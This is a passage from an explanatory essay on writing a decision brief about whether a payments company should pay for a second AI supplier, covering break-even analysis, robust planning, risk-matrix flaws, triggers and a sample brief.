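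Security researchers use this method for terrorism, where probabilities are also hard to defend. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, found that a second barrier in front of the cockpit was worth its cost if the chance of a successful attack like those of 11 September 2001 would otherwise be above 0.5% a year. Air marshals, who cost $1.2 billion a year, would be worth their cost only if they faced more than two such attacks every year. Most readers can see which is the better buy without a terrorism forecast. Sunstein (2024) recommends break-even analysis to financial regulators whose estimates of costs and benefits would otherwise be speculative.

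The answer is only as reliable as the estimates of cost, loss and share averted, so the team checked how wrong each could be before an adviser would change their recommendation.

| Input | Team's estimate | Reyes (6%) would refuse if it were | Holm (30%) would refuse if it were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $4 million | Above $6 million | Above $30 million |
| Loss | $250 million | Below $167 million | Below $33 million |
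| Share averted | 40% | Below 27% | Below about 5% |

Each margin looks comfortable for Reyes, but several smaller errors together could change Reyes's decision. If the cost is $5 million, the loss is $200 million and the share averted is 35%, the break-even probability rises to 7.1%. Reyes would then refuse, while Holm would still pay.

The share averted is usually the least certain of the three. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) calculated that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would pay for itself if there would otherwise be one attack on the scale of 11 September every 60 years. They assumed that the FBI removes 90% of the risk, which they called generous. If it removes 50%, there would otherwise have to be one such attack every 33 years for the budget to pay for itself.

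The inputs can also depend on one another. Holm's 30% comes partly from expecting governments to restrict several developers at once, in which case a second supplier would help less often. If the second supplier averted only 20% of the loss, the break-even probability would be 8%. Holm's forecast would still justify paying for it, but Reyes's would not if the team applied the same 20% there. The team should therefore pair each adviser's probability with that adviser's own assumptions about how much a second supplier would help.

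Break-even analysis also treats a 4% chance of losing $100 million as no worse than a certain bill for $4 million. Stewart and Mueller note that governments and large companies can usually reason this way because they can absorb the loss. Fennick has $125 million in cash, so a $250 million loss could bankrupt it. It could therefore sensibly pay for protection even if the chance of that loss were somewhat below 4%.

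### A plan for several futures

The calculation compares a second supplier with doing nothing, but Fennick could also run its own fraud-checking system on a model that anyone can download. Together, the second supplier and the in-house system would cost $20 million a year and avert 80% of the loss. The in-house system accounts for $16 million of that cost and averts an additional $100 million of the loss, so it is worth adding only if the chance is above 16%, and Reyes and Holm disagree on this point.

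In robust decision making, a method for cases like this, analysts test each plan against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than the best plan for the most likely future. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that plans built on a single forecast tend to go wrong in two ways. Either people can't agree on the forecast and do nothing, or they agree and are unprepared when it turns out to be wrong.

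A small version for Fennick adds the yearly cost of each plan to the average loss that remains, in millions of dollars:

| Plan | If the chance is 1% | If it is 6% | If it is 30% | Most it could cost beyond the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 2.5 | 15 | 75 | 40 |
| Two suppliers | 5.5 | 13 | 49 | 14 |
| Two suppliers and an in-house system | 20.5 | 23 | 35 | 18 |

Using two suppliers is the best plan only in the middle column, but it never costs over $14 million more than the best plan, so it is the most robust of the three by this measure. This result depends on which futures the team includes. If the team added a column for a 50% chance, using two suppliers could cost $34 million more than the best plan, and the in-house system would become the most robust.

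Testing a plan should also show how it could fail. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) did this for governments in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. For each kind of AI crisis, they took three yes-or-no questions and wrote a scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers, so that they didn't imagine only the crises they already feared. Fennick's team could ask whether the interruption lasts more than a month, whether it comes without notice, and whether it also stops the second supplier. The two-supplier plan fails in the four scenarios where the second supplier also stops, so Fennick also needs staff who can check the largest payments by hand.

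Mengesha and colleagues then ranked the capabilities governments might need under several rules. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries came near the top under most of them, which suggests that a government could start on these before agreeing how likely each crisis is. When they counted only actions that would stop a crisis outright, mobilising institutions fell sharply and containing a deployed AI system came first. They rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, mostly by their own judgement, and treat the ranking as an illustration.

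### What a risk matrix would hide

Many companies would put Fennick's problem on a risk matrix, a coloured grid of likelihood against impact. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. The matrices can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

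For example, suppose Fennick scores any likelihood from 5% to 25% as 4, any loss from $10 million to $50 million as 3, and any loss from $50 million to $250 million as 4, then multiplies the likelihood score by the loss score. A fraud with a 24% chance of costing $49 million scores 12, and a fire with a 6% chance of costing $51 million scores 16. The fire ranks higher even though the fraud's average loss, $11.8 million, is almost four times the fire's $3.1 million.

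Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random choice when the more likely risks are less severe, as is usual when a list runs from petty fraud to catastrophe. A matrix also leaves out what a remedy costs and how well it works.

The grids are not very easy to read either. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. In the first, members of the British public who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 of 18 comparison questions correctly. Those who read a short paragraph instead averaged 7.2, and the difference was not statistically significant. In the second, the researchers labelled the steps 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5, because each step stood for a fivefold increase. That raised the average from 7.6 to 10.4.

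Colour may add another bias. The Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind these experiments, reports that people favoured actions that moved a risk from one colour to another, and that highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A matrix is still a quick way to choose which of forty risks a board should discuss. Fennick's team uses its matrix for that and leaves it out of the brief.

### Options side by side

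An executive who sees one option at a time may not notice how much better another is. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested this on 191 US officials from 22 agencies. The officials read about hypothetical government programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it.

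The officials' valuations rose with impact, but far too slowly to be proportional. The elasticity was 0.33, which means that a programme with ten times the impact was worth only about 2.1 times as much to them. An official who would pay $3 million for the weaker version would pay about $6.4 million for the stronger one. (Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, the government's own summary, says that value rises 33% when impact rises 100%. For a doubling, an elasticity of 0.33 actually implies about 26%.)

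When two programmes appeared on the same page, the elasticity rose to 0.59, meaning officials valued a programme with ten times the impact about 3.9 times as much. Showing the yearly cost per person helped nearly as much, although the officials could have calculated it from the information they already had. Some officials may have had good reasons to value a small programme highly, such as wanting to launch something new, but those reasons alone shouldn't make their valuations depend on the page layout.

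Each pair compared two versions of the same programme, so the difference in impact was easy to see. It might be less obvious between a second supplier and a staff training course. Only 13% of the invited officials answered, and none of them was spending real money. Still, a table of options is easy to add, and Fennick's brief can include each option's break-even probability to help the chief executive compare them, as cost per person helped the officials.

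Tables can also mislead, because $4 million looks modest next to a $20 million in-house system. An analyst who wanted approval could add an expensive option just to make the price look smaller. Fennick's team includes the in-house system because Holm would really buy it.

### Why extinction doesn't fit the formula

The chief executive might ask why the team doesn't do the same calculation for human extinction. That calculation would need a price for the loss and an estimate of how much Fennick's money would reduce the risk.

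Mueller and Stewart report that economists often value a human life at $6–7 million. At $7 million each, eight billion lives come to $56 quadrillion, without counting anyone not yet born. Spending $4 million would then be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 14 billion. Fennick's choice of supplier would be worth $56 million if it lowered that chance by one in a billion, but only $56,000 if it lowered it by one in a trillion. Nobody can tell reductions that small apart, so the calculation can support any answer.

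The price put on human extinction is also doubtful. It counts extinction as eight billion separate deaths and assumes that someone survives to bear the loss. If the loss is infinite instead, the break-even probability is zero, and Fennick should spend everything it has on any measure with the slightest chance of helping.

Fennick would also pay the full cost, while nearly all the benefit would go to other people. Mengesha argues that AI developers tend to spend too little on preparing for AI disasters because the benefits are spread widely and the costs fall on a few. The argument applies even more strongly to a customer like Fennick.

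Fennick can still make some decisions that affect its approach to the largest risks. It can ask suppliers for outside safety reviews before it buys. It can limit what the AI may do without staff approval and plan how to operate for a week without the AI. It can also take a public position, for example on a bill requiring independent tests. Most of these steps also make sense for ordinary business reasons.

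One view is that the brief shouldn't mention extinction. The chief executive's job is to run a payments company with its shareholders' money, none of the options would noticeably change the risk, and a paragraph about the end of humanity could distract from the supplier question. The opposite view is that every customer is too small to matter alone, and if they all leave the subject out, no supplier will hear that its customers care. The chief executive will also read about extinction risk elsewhere, probably in a less careful form.

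The second argument is a good reason to write a brief about Fennick's public position, where speaking publicly is one of the company's options, but a weak reason to raise the subject in a brief about a backup supplier. In the supplier brief, one line saying what it leaves out seems enough.

### Sorting the options and setting triggers

The Federation of American Scientists describes three views of AI, from hype to superintelligence, and designed its recommendations to hold under all of them. Fennick's team used the same test to sort its options.

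| Group | Option | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound on every view | Keep the supplier's previous model tested and ready | Helps with ordinary faults as well as government orders |
| Sound on every view | Rehearse a day without AI twice a year | Helps whatever the cause |
| Sound on every view | Have staff approve the release of any held payment above $50,000 | Limits mistakes and fraud |
| Depends on a view | Second supplier | Worth it above 4% a year |
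| Depends on a view | Support for a testing bill | Depends on beliefs about AI and about regulation |
| Wait for a trigger | In-house system | Worth adding above 16%, and slow to build or undo |

The first three together cost $300,000 a year, and even someone who thinks AI is mostly hype should want them. The second supplier is in the middle group because a reader who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably refuse it, although neither adviser would.

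A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that reopens a decision or starts a prepared action. The team's trigger is a government stopping businesses from using all of one leading developer's models for more than seven days. "If AI regulation gets stricter" would be too vague. The June order would not have met the team's trigger because it covered two models, but it would have if the trigger said "any" instead of "all".

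That trigger can help Fennick prepare only for orders after the first, and the first might name Fennick's own supplier on a Friday evening. If an in-house system takes a year to build, Fennick would still be exposed for that year, which is a reason to have the second supplier now.

Mengesha warns that triggers set too low cause false alarms that damage credibility, while triggers set too high let harm build up unnoticed. Indicators also become less useful if nobody has time to watch them, so each of Fennick's triggers has a named owner. The finance director owns the simplest one. If the second supplier's price goes above $6 million, Reyes and Holm no longer agree and the decision reopens.

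### One paragraph, three ways

The team drafted the central paragraph three times. The first version was alarmed:

> AI is slipping out of human control, and experts warn that catastrophe could be months away. In June the US government took the world's most powerful AI offline without warning, and hundreds of millions of people lost access. If this happens to our supplier, Fennick may not survive. We must act before it is too late.

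Much of this has some basis, including the threat to Fennick's survival. But the paragraph leaves out that older models kept working in June and that access returned after 19 days. "Act" could mean spending $300,000 or $20 million. A colleague who disliked the tone then wrote this:

> Some stakeholders are concerned about relying on too few AI suppliers. The likelihood of a disruption is hard to assess, but the impact could be significant. Management may want to consider proportionate steps to make the company more resilient.

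Nobody could object to any of it, and it would fit almost any company in any year since 2023. It mainly protects its author, who can claim to have warned everyone if the supplier fails and to have stayed calm if it doesn't. The chief executive learns nothing from it. The version the team kept is hardly longer than the alarmed one:

> Losing our AI supplier for a month would cost us about $250 million. One adviser puts the chance of this at 6% a year and the other at 30%, and the evidence for both figures is thin. A second supplier would cost $4 million a year and avert about 40% of the loss, which is worth paying for if the chance is above 4% a year. Both estimates are above that, so we recommend it.

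### The brief

> **Should we pay for a second AI supplier?**
>
> To the chief executive, from the risk team, 4 December 2026. We need your decision by 31 January 2027. If we do nothing, we renew with one supplier for three years.
>
> **Recommendation.** We recommend signing with a second supplier for $4 million a year and spending another $300,000 a year on the three precautions below. We do not recommend building our own system yet.
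>
> **The risk.** One supplier's AI checks all our payments for fraud. Losing all of its models for a month would cost us about $250 million, which is twice our cash reserves. Two outside advisers put the chance at 6% and 30% a year. We have low confidence in both figures because we know of no payments company that has lost its AI this way. The nearest case was in June 2026, when a US government order led a developer to withdraw its two newest models for 19 days without notice. Its older models kept working.
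>
> | Option | Yearly cost | Share of loss averted | Worth paying if the yearly chance is above |
> |---|---|---|---|
> | One supplier | No extra cost | None | – |
> | Two suppliers | $4 million | 40% | 4% |
> | Two suppliers and our own system | $20 million | 80% | 16% for the extra $16 million |
>
> **Where the advisers disagree.** Both figures support a second supplier, but only the 30% figure supports building our own system as well. We would wait, because we can start building later but could not easily reverse the decision. If you think the 30% figure has more than about a 40% chance of being right, there is a good case for starting now.
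>
> **The case against.** A second supplier is no help if the same event stops both, which we assume would happen half the time. If it would happen more than two-thirds of the time, a second supplier would not be worth its cost at a 6% yearly chance.
>
> **Precautions.** Whichever option you choose, we advise keeping our supplier's previous model ready to use, rehearsing a day without AI twice a year, and having staff approve the release of any held payment above $50,000.
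>
> **When we will come back to you.** We will do so if any of these happens:
>
> - A government stops businesses using all of one leading developer's models for more than a week (head of legal).
> - The second supplier's price passes $6 million (finance director).
> - A rehearsal shows that switching takes more than 48 hours (head of operations).
>
> **Not covered.** This brief does not consider whether AI threatens humanity, because none of these options would noticeably change that risk. We can write separately about whether Fennick should support AI safety laws.

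The team had a reason for each of the main choices:

| Choice | Reason |
|---|---|
| The title is a question | The chief executive can answer it with yes or no |
| The recommendation comes before the evidence | A reader who stops early still knows what the team wants |
| The loss appears next to the cash reserves | The chief executive already knows that figure and can see that the loss might be ruinous |
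| Both advisers' figures appear, with no average | The average is 18%, which would favour the in-house system without showing that one adviser rejects it |
| The brief gives the 40% point for the in-house system | The recommendation to wait depends on a judgement that the chief executive may not share |
| "Its older models kept working" | Without it, June looks like the $250 million event, which it was not |
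| The case against has its own paragraph | The assumption about both suppliers failing together is the one most likely to be wrong |
| Each trigger has an owner | Somebody has to notice when it happens |

The 40% point comes from the same weighting as for the two groups in the 2023 debate. If w is the chance that Holm is right, 6% + w × 24% reaches 16% when w is about 0.42.

The team also cut a good deal of accurate material. It removed the LEAP panel's estimate of a 62% chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 because such an event need not involve Fennick's supplier. It cut a paragraph on the wide disagreement among experts about extinction for a similar reason. It also cut the range of dates for artificial general intelligence, since the contract ends in January 2030 and the case for a backup doesn't depend on those dates. The team kept all three in a folder in case the chief executive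 asks about them.
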